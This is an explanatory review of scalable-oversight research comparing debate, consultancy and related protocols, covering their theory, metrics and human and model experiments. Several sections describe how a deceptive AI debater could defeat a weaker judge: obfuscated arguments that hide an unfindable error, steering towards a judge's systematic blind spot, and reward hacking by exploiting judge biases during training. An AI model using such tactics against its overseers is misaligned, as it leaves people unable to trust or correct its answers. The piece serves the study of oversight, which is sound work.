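# How debate, consultancy and related oversight protocols hold up as the AI outgrows its judge

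## The protocols, and what it means for one to fail gracefully

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor accurately judge or train a stronger AI. Developers today shape AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a training procedure rewards the ones they prefer, and the model learns to produce more like them. Scalable oversight is needed because RLHF works only as well as the people judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) noted that RLHF can fail once a task is too complicated for a person to assess directly. They proposed having two AIs argue against each other, with a person deciding which gave the more truthful and useful information.

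The judge may also be a machine. Developers already use one model to score another during training, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes having each generation of models judge the next as a natural course for AI development. Whether the judge is a person or an older model, it ends up less skilled than the AI it judges. The AI may then learn to win verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking.

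From here on, "deceiver" means any AI arguing for a false answer, whether or not it intends to deceive. An experimenter may have assigned it the false answer, it may be mistaken, or training may have rewarded it for telling the judge what the judge likes to hear.

### One round of each protocol

A protocol sets who speaks, in what order, and what the judge has to decide. The baseline is direct answering, in which the judge receives a question, usually with two candidate answers, and picks one without help. If the judge is less accurate under a protocol than under this baseline, the protocol has done harm. When an experiment hides a source text from the judge, researchers often run direct answering again with the text visible to get a rough ceiling on the judge's accuracy.

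In assigned consultancy, the experimenter gives a single AI, the consultant, one of two answers to argue for, and half the time it is the wrong one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both this version and an open one in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The consultant reasons in private and writes an argument, the judge reads it and asks a probing question, and after a fixed number of exchanges the judge gives a verdict. The even split between right and wrong answers imitates a worst case of RLHF, in which the human feedback does not distinguish the two. The researchers concede that it also makes consultancy easier for debate to beat.

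In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues reused their assigned consultancies, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own, so a consultant arguing for a wrong answer in that data had itself got the question wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had the AI write and then defend its own solution to a coding or logic problem, and the judge ruled the solution correct or incorrect. Everyday chatbot use is much like this, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, because one model argues for its answer and a person who may know less asks follow-up questions and decides whether to believe it.

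Debate puts two AIs, usually copies of one model, on opposite sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters write an opening of up to 100 words without seeing the other's. Each then reads both openings and writes again, and then once more. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Some experiments let the second debater reply within the same round, but Carro and colleagues avoided this because earlier work found that it can favour the second speaker.

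One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The hope is that this narrows a question too big for the judge to one the judge can answer. OpenAI gave the example of choosing where to go on holiday. If one AI has done the research and recommends Alaska, a person can hardly tell whether Alaska is the best choice. A rival AI can dispute the recommendation and steer the argument to simpler and simpler points of fact, until they reach one the person can settle.

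In proposer-critic debate, a proposer solves the problem and shows its work, a critic comments on the solution, and the judge rules on the proposer's answer instead of choosing between two ready-made ones. The critic's incentives vary between studies, and this affects the results. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, and both AIs can win. In the training study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times. The proposer's reward is the share of votes that accept the solution, and the critic gets the rest, so six accepting votes give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge in that study rules on the final answer, not the reasoning, so a judge that spots a faulty step still has to work out whether the answer is still correct, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

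### Three ways to widen the gap

Researchers don't have a superhuman AI and a human judge to test on every question of interest, so they simulate the capability gap between the two.

The oldest stand-in for an AI that outgrows its judge is an information gap. The debaters see a document that the judge does not, and they quote from it. Adhikari and Lapata, in *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, use a visual variant in which the debaters see an image and the judge reads only text. The debaters need not be cleverer than the judge and could even be two copies of it. The judge lacks a fact, which a debater can supply by quoting the right line, often with a software tool confirming that the line appears in the source.

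Another approach pairs a stronger model with a weaker judge and hides no information from the judge. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Their judges ranged from other companies' leading models to small open ones, and also included people with no expertise in the subject. The team ranked the models by public benchmarks, which it admits is a limited measure. Elasky and colleagues reported how often each model solves the problems alone, and the gap between the stronger model and its judge varied widely. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, a difference of 50 percentage points. In one of their coding pairs, the difference was 8.5 points.

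The remaining method is to raise the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the experimenter has selected or trained the AI to win the judge's approval. A light form has the AI write four arguments and submit the most persuasive. A heavy form is reinforcement learning against the judge's verdicts over many steps. In the training study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems alone. The model in training began with no skill advantage, scoring slightly below the judge, but soon pulled ahead.

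A result from one of these set-ups may not hold in another, because the judge needs something different in each. A judge that reads carefully and checks every quotation may do very well when the only obstacle is a hidden document, yet be unable to find the one wrong line in a long derivation it can see in full. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the earlier gain came from fetching evidence rather than from better checking.

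Pairing has its own confound. The stronger model writes better and knows more, but it is also right more often, and its developers have trained it to be honest. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that such training may hamper a debater assigned to defend a falsehood. A strong model can therefore be bad at deceiving, and a judge that holds up against it has not been tested against a system making a full effort to deceive.

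Training an AI to win can lead it to find weaknesses in the judge that it would not find through general ability alone. A judge's mild preference for long answers, for example, may do little damage until the AI learns to exploit it in training. Something like this happened in early runs of the 2026 training study, in which critics with no word limit grew wordier and soon won almost every time. The theory behind debate also concerns AIs that have finished training on the game, so tests that merely prompt a model to debate provide only indirect evidence about it.

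All three methods share a weakness when the judge is a model. The judge resembles the AI it is judging in architecture and training data, whereas a human judging a superhuman system would not.

### What the studies measure

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Answer accuracy is the share of the AI's own proposed answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides. The two can differ widely. If the AI is always right and the judge flips a coin, answer accuracy is 100% and judge accuracy is 50%. If the AI is always wrong and the judge rejects every answer, answer accuracy is 0% and judge accuracy is 100%.

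Whether the judge's accuracy or the trained AI's accuracy matters depends on how the verdicts are used. A person deciding whether to act on an answer needs the judge to be right about that answer. A developer who turns verdicts into rewards cares whether the AI is right after training. A fairly inaccurate judge can still train an AI to be right, provided the judge's errors don't follow a pattern the AI can learn. If they do, the reward rises while the answers get worse, as Kenton and colleagues saw when their judge had no critic.

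Judge accuracy also lumps together two different mistakes, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptance does more harm in training, because it teaches the AI that flawed reasoning pays, whereas false rejection only withholds a reward. Zhang and colleagues, who study a person reviewing one model's answer, set a separate limit on each error because the two pull against each other: every extra check makes a false claim likelier to be caught and a true one likelier to be thrown out by mistake. Two further measures deal with the problem by counting all four outcomes:

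- TP, correct answers that the judge accepts
- FN, correct answers that the judge rejects
- FP, wrong answers that the judge accepts
- TN, wrong answers that the judge rejects

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of two scores, one for correct answers, $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, and one for wrong answers, $2TN/(2TN+FP+FN)$. The two groups therefore count equally, even when wrong answers are rare. Elasky and colleagues chose it because accuracy would reward a judge that gives the same verdict every time, and consultancy pushes judges towards doing that.

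The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers are correct, and that the judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers. Let $a = TP/(TP+FN)$ be the share of correct answers that it accepts, and $b = FP/(FP+TN)$ the share of wrong ones. Then

$$\text{MCC}=(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

This measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information. The 2026 training study defines reward hacking as a fall in this number during training. That definition covers both a judge that has become too credulous and one that a critic has persuaded to reject everything.

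An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, measures skill at winning. Each player gets a score calculated from wins and losses, and the difference between two scores gives the expected win rate. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which evolved debating prompts through tournaments, average ratings rose by roughly 100 to 150 points over the first five generations. A lead of that size means winning 64% to 70% of the time. A debater's rating reflects success with one particular judge, and it can be computed without knowing the right answers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give each model separate ratings as overseer and as adversary, and compare these with a general-ability rating from a public site where people vote on chatbots' replies. They acknowledge that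 such votes may partly reflect what people like.

### The shape of the curve

Suppose we plot judge accuracy against the capability gap, with one line for each protocol. A protocol declines gracefully if its line slopes down gently and stays above the line for direct answering. A slightly larger gap then causes only slightly more errors, and an overseer who has measured the slope has some warning. A protocol collapses if its accuracy drops steeply when the gap widens slightly, or falls below that of direct answering. Nobody can say exactly where a gentle slope becomes steep, so the comparison with direct answering is the firmer test.

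That comparison depends on whether the experimenter widens the gap by strengthening the AI or by weakening the judge. Strengthening the AI doesn't change the accuracy of direct answering, since the AI plays no part in it. But direct answering gets less accurate when the judge is weakened, so a protocol can lose a good deal of accuracy and still become more useful relative to no help at all.

Assigned consultancy can become less accurate simply because the consultant becomes more persuasive. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so judge accuracy equals 50% plus half the difference between the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a more persuasive consultant raises both rates towards 100%, accuracy falls towards 50%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with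 stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

A flat line can also mislead. In Engels and colleagues' model of skill at any oversight game, an AI cannot play at all below one level of general ability, improves as its ability rises above that level, and gains nothing from extra ability past a second level. If every AI in an experiment is below the first level, the judge will look robust until a more capable AI passes that level.

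A ranking reversal occurs when the better of two protocols at one gap between AI and judge is the worse one at another. At least one has appeared in real data. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the consensus. The collaborative format beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge, but fell behind by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. The proposed explanation is that a weak judge can't follow a sophisticated debate, while a strong one learns from it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three judges and one pair of AIs.

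### Where consultancy and debate change places

Reversals can also happen when neither the judge nor the AI's skill at arguing has changed. The numbers in this example are invented. An AI proposes an answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In open consultancy the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones. In debate, where a second AI argues against the proposal, it accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the AI is right a fraction $p$ of the time, judge accuracy is

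$$\text{consultancy: } 0.95p + 0.15(1-p) \qquad \text{debate: } 0.80p + 0.60(1-p)$$

When the AI is right 90% of the time, the judge is correct 87% of the time with consultancy and 78% with debate. When the AI is right half the time, the judge is correct 55% of the time with consultancy and 70% with debate. Switching from consultancy to debate makes the judge reject 15 more of every 100 correct answers, but also catch 45 more of every 100 wrong ones. The switch therefore improves the judge's accuracy only if there are fewer than three correct answers for every wrong one, which means the AI is right less than 75% of the time.

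| AI is right | Protocol | Judge accuracy | Wrong answers among those accepted | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Open consultancy | 87% | 9% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 90% | Debate | 78% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 75% | Open consultancy | 75% | 23% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 75% | Debate | 75% | 14% | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 50% | Open consultancy | 55% | 47% | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 50% | Debate | 70% | 33% | 0.70 | 0.41 |

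Debate has the higher macro-F1 and MCC throughout (right-hand columns), even when 90% of the answers are correct and its judge accuracy is nine points below consultancy's. The consultancy judge scores well on accuracy there mainly because it accepts nearly every answer. A judge that accepted every answer unread would be 90% accurate and beat both protocols, while providing no oversight. Two studies could therefore run the same experiment, report different measures and disagree about which protocol is better.

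The invented consultancy judge resembles a real one. It would accept 90% of answers if an experimenter assigned them and made half of them wrong, and the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, describes an AI judge in an earlier consultancy experiment that believed the arguing AI about 90% of the time. The invented debate figures are more generous than real ones. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points, rather than the invented 45, but left the rejection of right answers roughly unchanged. If adding a critic didn't make the judge reject any more right answers, there would be no crossing point, and debate would be ahead at every value of $p$ below 100%.

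Measured values of $p$ fall on both sides of 75%. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an AI that could choose its answer picked the right one on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of ordinary questions and 71% of questions with images. In experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, two GPT-5-mini proposers were both right in 82% of rounds on one benchmark and 44% on another. Two proposers running the smaller Qwen3-8B were both right in 67% and 6% of rounds on the same benchmarks.

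This makes it hard to say in general which protocol works better as the AI becomes more capable. On a fixed set of questions, a better model is right more often, which favours consultancy. But people give better models harder questions, and training against a weak judge can make the answers worse. Both of these effects favour debate. The acceptance rates would also change. If a more persuasive deceiver got 60% of its wrong answers past the judge in debate instead of 40%, and the other rates stayed the same, the crossing point would fall from 75% to 62.5%, and consultancy would have the higher judge accuracy over a wider range.

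## What theory predicts when the debaters are far stronger than the judge

Mathematics can help answer whether a more capable deceiver gets more wrong answers past the judge in a debate. Irving and colleagues studied this using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replaced the human judge with a simple program and gave the debaters unlimited computing power, which made the gap between debater and judge as wide as possible. They then worked out which questions the program could still settle correctly.

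### What one adviser can prove, and what two can

The judge's program runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for what a judge can do in practice, because a program that doubled its steps with every extra symbol would need about $10^{30}$ steps for a 100-symbol question.

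A problem belongs to the class NP if every true "yes" answer has evidence that such a program can check. Suppose a planner has 300 yes-or-no choices to make and a long list of rules about which choices clash. Finding a plan that obeys every rule may mean searching through $2^{300}$ combinations, but checking a finished plan only means reading it against the rules. Consultancy works well here because a brilliant consultant can find the plan and the judge can check it. If no such plan exists, a consultant arguing that one does has no valid plan to show, however clever it is.

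Some questions have no known evidence that short. Can the first player force a win from this position in Go, within a fixed number of moves? A consultant can name a good first move, but the judge also needs to know what happens after every reply, and after every answer to every reply. If $q$ is the question, $x_0, x_1, \dots$ are the moves and $H$ is the judge's program, the claim has the form

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\dots)=1$$

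Here $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". Every problem in the class PSPACE has this form. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

Two debaters can settle such a claim by playing out a single sequence of moves. The one arguing for "yes" picks the $\exists$ moves, the other picks the $\forall$ moves, and the judge runs $H$ on the result. The "yes" side has a winning move at every turn if the claim is true, and the opponent does if it is false. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game between two Go professionals by counting the final score without understanding the moves. Irving and colleagues concluded that, with the best possible play, a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE problem by debate but only NP problems with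 a single adviser. On this account, whether debate beats consultancy or only ties with it depends on the kind of problem, not on the strength of the AI.

The comparison is a little unfair to consultancy, because a judge who asks a single adviser randomly chosen questions can also settle every PSPACE problem, by the classical theorem IP = PSPACE. This method requires the judge's checking procedure to be written out as algebra. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call it implausible that anyone could adapt the method to human judgement, because they would have to "read the code" behind it. Debate's theoretical advantage therefore depends on treating the judge as a black box, which seems reasonable for people.

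### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps, and each step squares the current number and keeps the last six digits. One AI, Alice, states the final number, and another, Bob, disputes it. The judge has time to check only one step.

Alice must first give the number after 512 steps, the midpoint of the calculation. If her final number is wrong, then either the starting number doesn't lead to her midpoint number, or her midpoint number doesn't lead to her final one, or both. Bob names a faulty half, Alice gives the number at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after ten rounds the original 1,024 steps are reduced to one, which the judge checks. A calculation of about a million steps would take twenty rounds, and the judge would still check only one step.

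Bob has to pick the half containing the error in every round, because after one wrong choice Alice is defending a stretch with no error in it. If he is right in 95% of rounds, he catches a false result in 60% of ten-round debates and 36% of twenty-round debates. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly optimal play would also be nearly honest, but admit they have no solid argument for this.

The debaters must also be evenly matched. If one is much stronger, it may lie in ways that the other can't refute, so the 2018 proposal uses two copies of one model. And the judge must be limited only by computing time, which means it never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' ability matters, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

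If all of these conditions hold, the judge is right every time, however much stronger the AIs are. Irving and colleagues say that, apart from small experiments with images, their 2018 paper supports this only by analogy. The halving method also fails when the calculation involves chance. Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable, and Bob would have no single bad step to point at. The theorem holds again if the random events are fixed in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real AIs could learn to play the resulting game.

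### When nobody can find the error

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions in which people served as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

A deceptive debater picks a sub-claim that would support its answer, that is probably true if the answer is right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then argues for that sub-claim in the same way, using a further sub-claim. After many repetitions, the debater has made many reasonable-sounding claims, some of them false, and doesn't know which.

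This breaks the halving method. Suppose Bob knows that Alice's final number is wrong, perhaps from long experience with similar calculations, but can't work out what the number should be after 512 steps. He has to guess which half contains the error, and guess again at each later halving. If there is one bad step, his chance of reaching it is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, which is no better than picking a step at random. Bob could rerun a calculation of only 1,024 steps, but the problem arises when the calculation is too long for either AI to run.

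Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a huge number that quick tests show is not prime, but whose factors are extremely hard to find. A deceiver claims that it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could find the factors by repeating this with new values of $X$.

A judge who rejects every argument that might hide an error would also reject some honest ones, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. A dishonest opponent can insist that an honest argument contains a mistake without being able to say where. Whether or not there is a mistake, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps almost all pass inspection. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the two sides' probabilities for a final claim differed by at most about four percentage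 points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

They also restated the limit in complexity terms. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are those the judge can check, with the help of random numbers, from a proof written by a single adviser. Debate then loses its advantage over consulting one adviser.

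### Protocols that leave less room to hide

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one reply, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps that the judge could check. In the example, she lists all 1,024 numbers, Bob goes through them instead of having to guess, and the judge rules on the one step he disputes. This works only if the complete argument is short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a demanding condition because a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long to produce in a form a person can judge. A wider gap between AI and judge probably makes the condition harder to meet, because more of the AI's shortcuts have to be spelled out.

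*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks one probability to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Alice has hidden an error that neither of them can find, Bob can assign low probabilities and she can't show that any of them is unreasonable. For any fixed dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average over the questions without using much more computation than the prover.

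An honest Alice, however, needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't overturned by small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims. The 1,024-step calculation is extremely unstable. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole calculation has only a 36% chance of being right, yet Alice has little basis for disputing the 99.9% for any one step. If she can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true, which the team considers the safer mistake. The original proof also defined stability incorrectly, but three of the authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

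Li and colleagues, a team that includes those three, went on to measure how fragile an argument is and built a protocol around the answer. Alice states which of her sub-claims are true. Bob may object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or he may pick a sub-claim at random to examine further. The measure, called fractional block sensitivity, is

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i \quad\text{with every } t_i\ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1$$

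for every set $B$ of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion. Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims form one of these sets, so Bob lands on one of them with a chance of at least $1/\rho$.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. Bob then has at least about a 26% chance of finding one of them by picking at random, and $\rho$ is about 3.9. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about one of them is enough to make her conclusion wrong. Bob's chance may then be as low as 2%, and $\rho$ is 50.

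With $d$ levels of sub-claims, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least $\rho^{-d}$ per debate, so he needs roughly $\rho^d$ debates. In the halving example, both halves must be right, so $\rho=2$ at each of the ten levels and Bob needs roughly $2^{10}=1{,}024$ debates. Li and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible if the judge is a black box. When $\rho$ is 2 throughout, Bob and the judge together need at least 820 checks to be right 90% of the time, which is not far below checking everything.

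The newer protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also only needs to understand how the argument fits together, not which parts are false, so he may not need to be as capable as Alice.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

A proof that honesty wins at equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach that equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to the next lie.

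Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover-estimator debate with real models in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper. Both roles began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Two larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, labelled the sub-claims true or false by majority vote over repeated checks, and these labels were treated as ground truth. The estimator trained at every iteration to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and these labels. The prover trained at every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

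Over up to 100 iterations, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even when it could see the passage. An 8-billion-parameter version was just as erratic after four days of training.

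Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence for that is thin. The prover hardly changed from its starting point, so it never began responding to the incentives, and these models may have been too weak to break a claim into sensible parts. Guan and Hou list model size, shallow debates and the lack of any test for obfuscation among their limitations. The judging models were also far stronger than the debaters, whereas scalable oversight is concerned with judges weaker than the models they oversee. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train at this scale but doesn't establish how it would behave with capable debaters.

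### When the judge gets a step wrong

All of these protocols save the judge time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a calculation made of $s$ simple logic gates, the judge has to read at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits of the debate. One debater, Alice, writes down the value at every gate, and the other, Bob, gives the address of one that he says is wrong. With 1,024 gates, the judge reads 13 bits: ten for the address and three for Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the transcript may be enormous even though the judge reads almost none of it.

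This is a great help to an overseer with little time, but the whole verdict now depends on how the judge reads one step. If the judge gets 1% of steps wrong at random, an honest Bob who leads the debate to the false step still wins 99% of the time, however long the calculation. If the judge instead always misjudges one unusual kind of step, which makes up 1% of all steps, a test on random steps would show the same 99% accuracy. But a deceiver that has discovered the weakness can make its one false step of that kind and win every time.

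Carro and colleagues describe *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) as arguing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that overseers should look at the judge's worst performance on claims that a deceiver can steer towards. The complexity results don't protect against people's predictable biases, which are the subject of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

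Random judging errors can also undermine a protocol that needs many repetitions. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, suppose Bob has a 1-in-16 chance of catching a lie in each debate. Running 48 debates would then catch it 95% of the time. But if one loss is enough to condemn Alice, a judge with a 1% error rate would condemn an honest Alice 38% of the time. Counting losses instead of acting on the first one would help, as long as the judge's error rate is well below Bob's chance of catching a lie.

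A judge's mistakes do even more damage when the AI is trained on the verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied AIs that must learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts without ever seeing the truth. They constructed problems on which the best learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to $d\times k$ if $k$ rounds have corrupted verdicts. In ordinary online learning, $k$ corrupted labels add only about $k$ mistakes and some smaller terms. These are worst cases, and real training may go better, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge with a 1% error rate will produce an AI with a similar one.

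Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of seven 97%. But if the judges share a weakness, so that each gets a certain claim right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of seven only 29%. A deceiver that finds such a claim therefore gains from a larger jury. Model judges seem to share errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, just 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. Carro and colleagues also found that when most members of a panel were copies of one model with the same false belief, voting preserved the error.

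### What the curves should look like

Under the 2018 theorem, judge accuracy in debate stays at 100% however large the capability gap becomes. Consultancy does equally well on questions where a true answer comes with evidence that the judge can check. On other questions, a judge that can't check the consultant's case has no guaranteed way to do better than direct answering.

Once the debaters have finite computing power, the success of debate depends less on how far they outmatch the judge than on how long the argument is relative to what the honest debater can search for flaws. Making both debaters stronger on a fixed set of questions should therefore help, even though it widens their lead over the judge. Harder questions can undo the gain. When nobody can find the flaws, the judge must either trust long arguments and accept false ones or distrust them and reject true ones. If half the claims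 are false, either policy is right 50% of the time. Prover-estimator debate should fail mainly by rejecting true claims.

If the judge makes systematic errors, its accuracy should stay level and then drop suddenly when the deceiver discovers the weakness. Accuracy measured before the drop doesn't show that it is coming, and the theory doesn't predict where it will occur. An experimenter who keeps swapping in stronger models might never see the drop, but training a weaker model against the same judge could produce it quickly.

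## Reading tests in which the judge cannot see the text

The first researchers to measure how judge accuracy changes as the arguing side becomes more persuasive gave the debaters a short story and kept it from the judge. They reported that accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy, a pattern that is still a large part of the case for debate. Their studies date from 2022 to 2024 and used either people or models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3. Current models have long surpassed these, so the accuracy figures themselves are out of date.

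### One story, two answers

The studies all use QuALITY, a 2022 collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the texts are old science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which a judge is unlikely to know. The experimenters usually keep the hard questions, which most people got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but careful readers got right. Of the four answers to each question, they keep the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

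*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an alien ship has captured some people and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both sides can quote the ship worrying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged.

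In most of the later studies, software checks each quotation against the story and marks exact matches as verified. This confirms that a line is in the story, but no quotation can prove that something is missing. For example, this story has no bounty hunter, but no single line shows that. In a debate, the honest side can challenge its opponent to quote a line in which one appears, and the judge can draw a conclusion if the opponent doesn't. A consultant who claims that the story has bounty hunters faces that challenge only if the judge thinks of it.

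### Quotations helped, arguments didn't

In the earliest of these experiments, judges could see the full story, but for only 90 seconds. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had 14 freelance writers read whole stories and argue for one answer in up to 500 characters, with up to three short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers. With the story alone, they answered 63–70% of questions correctly, depending on how the team had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to 72–74%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68–72%.

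One possible reason was that the two writers never responded to each other. The two-turn study therefore added written rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Judges who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain.

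Debate did poorly in these experiments, but the comparison was demanding. The judges in the comparison group already had quotations that a careful reader had picked out, so the experiments tested whether prose adds anything to well-chosen evidence. Neither experiment included consultancy.

### Human debaters against human consultants

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story entirely from the judges and recruited better debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team, and everyone took turns debating and judging. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. As in all the studies below, consultants were assigned the answer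 they argued for.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and judges saw less of the story in them, 3.5% against 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so a debater needs fewer quotations than a consultant.

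The team then replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4 and kept the human judges. Accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. With skilled people instead of GPT-4, accuracy was six percentage points higher in debate and six lower in consultancy. This is an early hint that accuracy under the two protocols diverges as debaters and consultants become more skilled, but the test compared only two skill levels, and the differences between GPT-4 and people were too small to be statistically significant.

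GPT-4 differed from the human participants in more than skill. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for dishonest GPT-4 consultants. Judges made more mistakes when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, choosing wrongly in 26% of cases. GPT-4 also used evidence poorly, as 35% of the material it quoted in debates had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for people.

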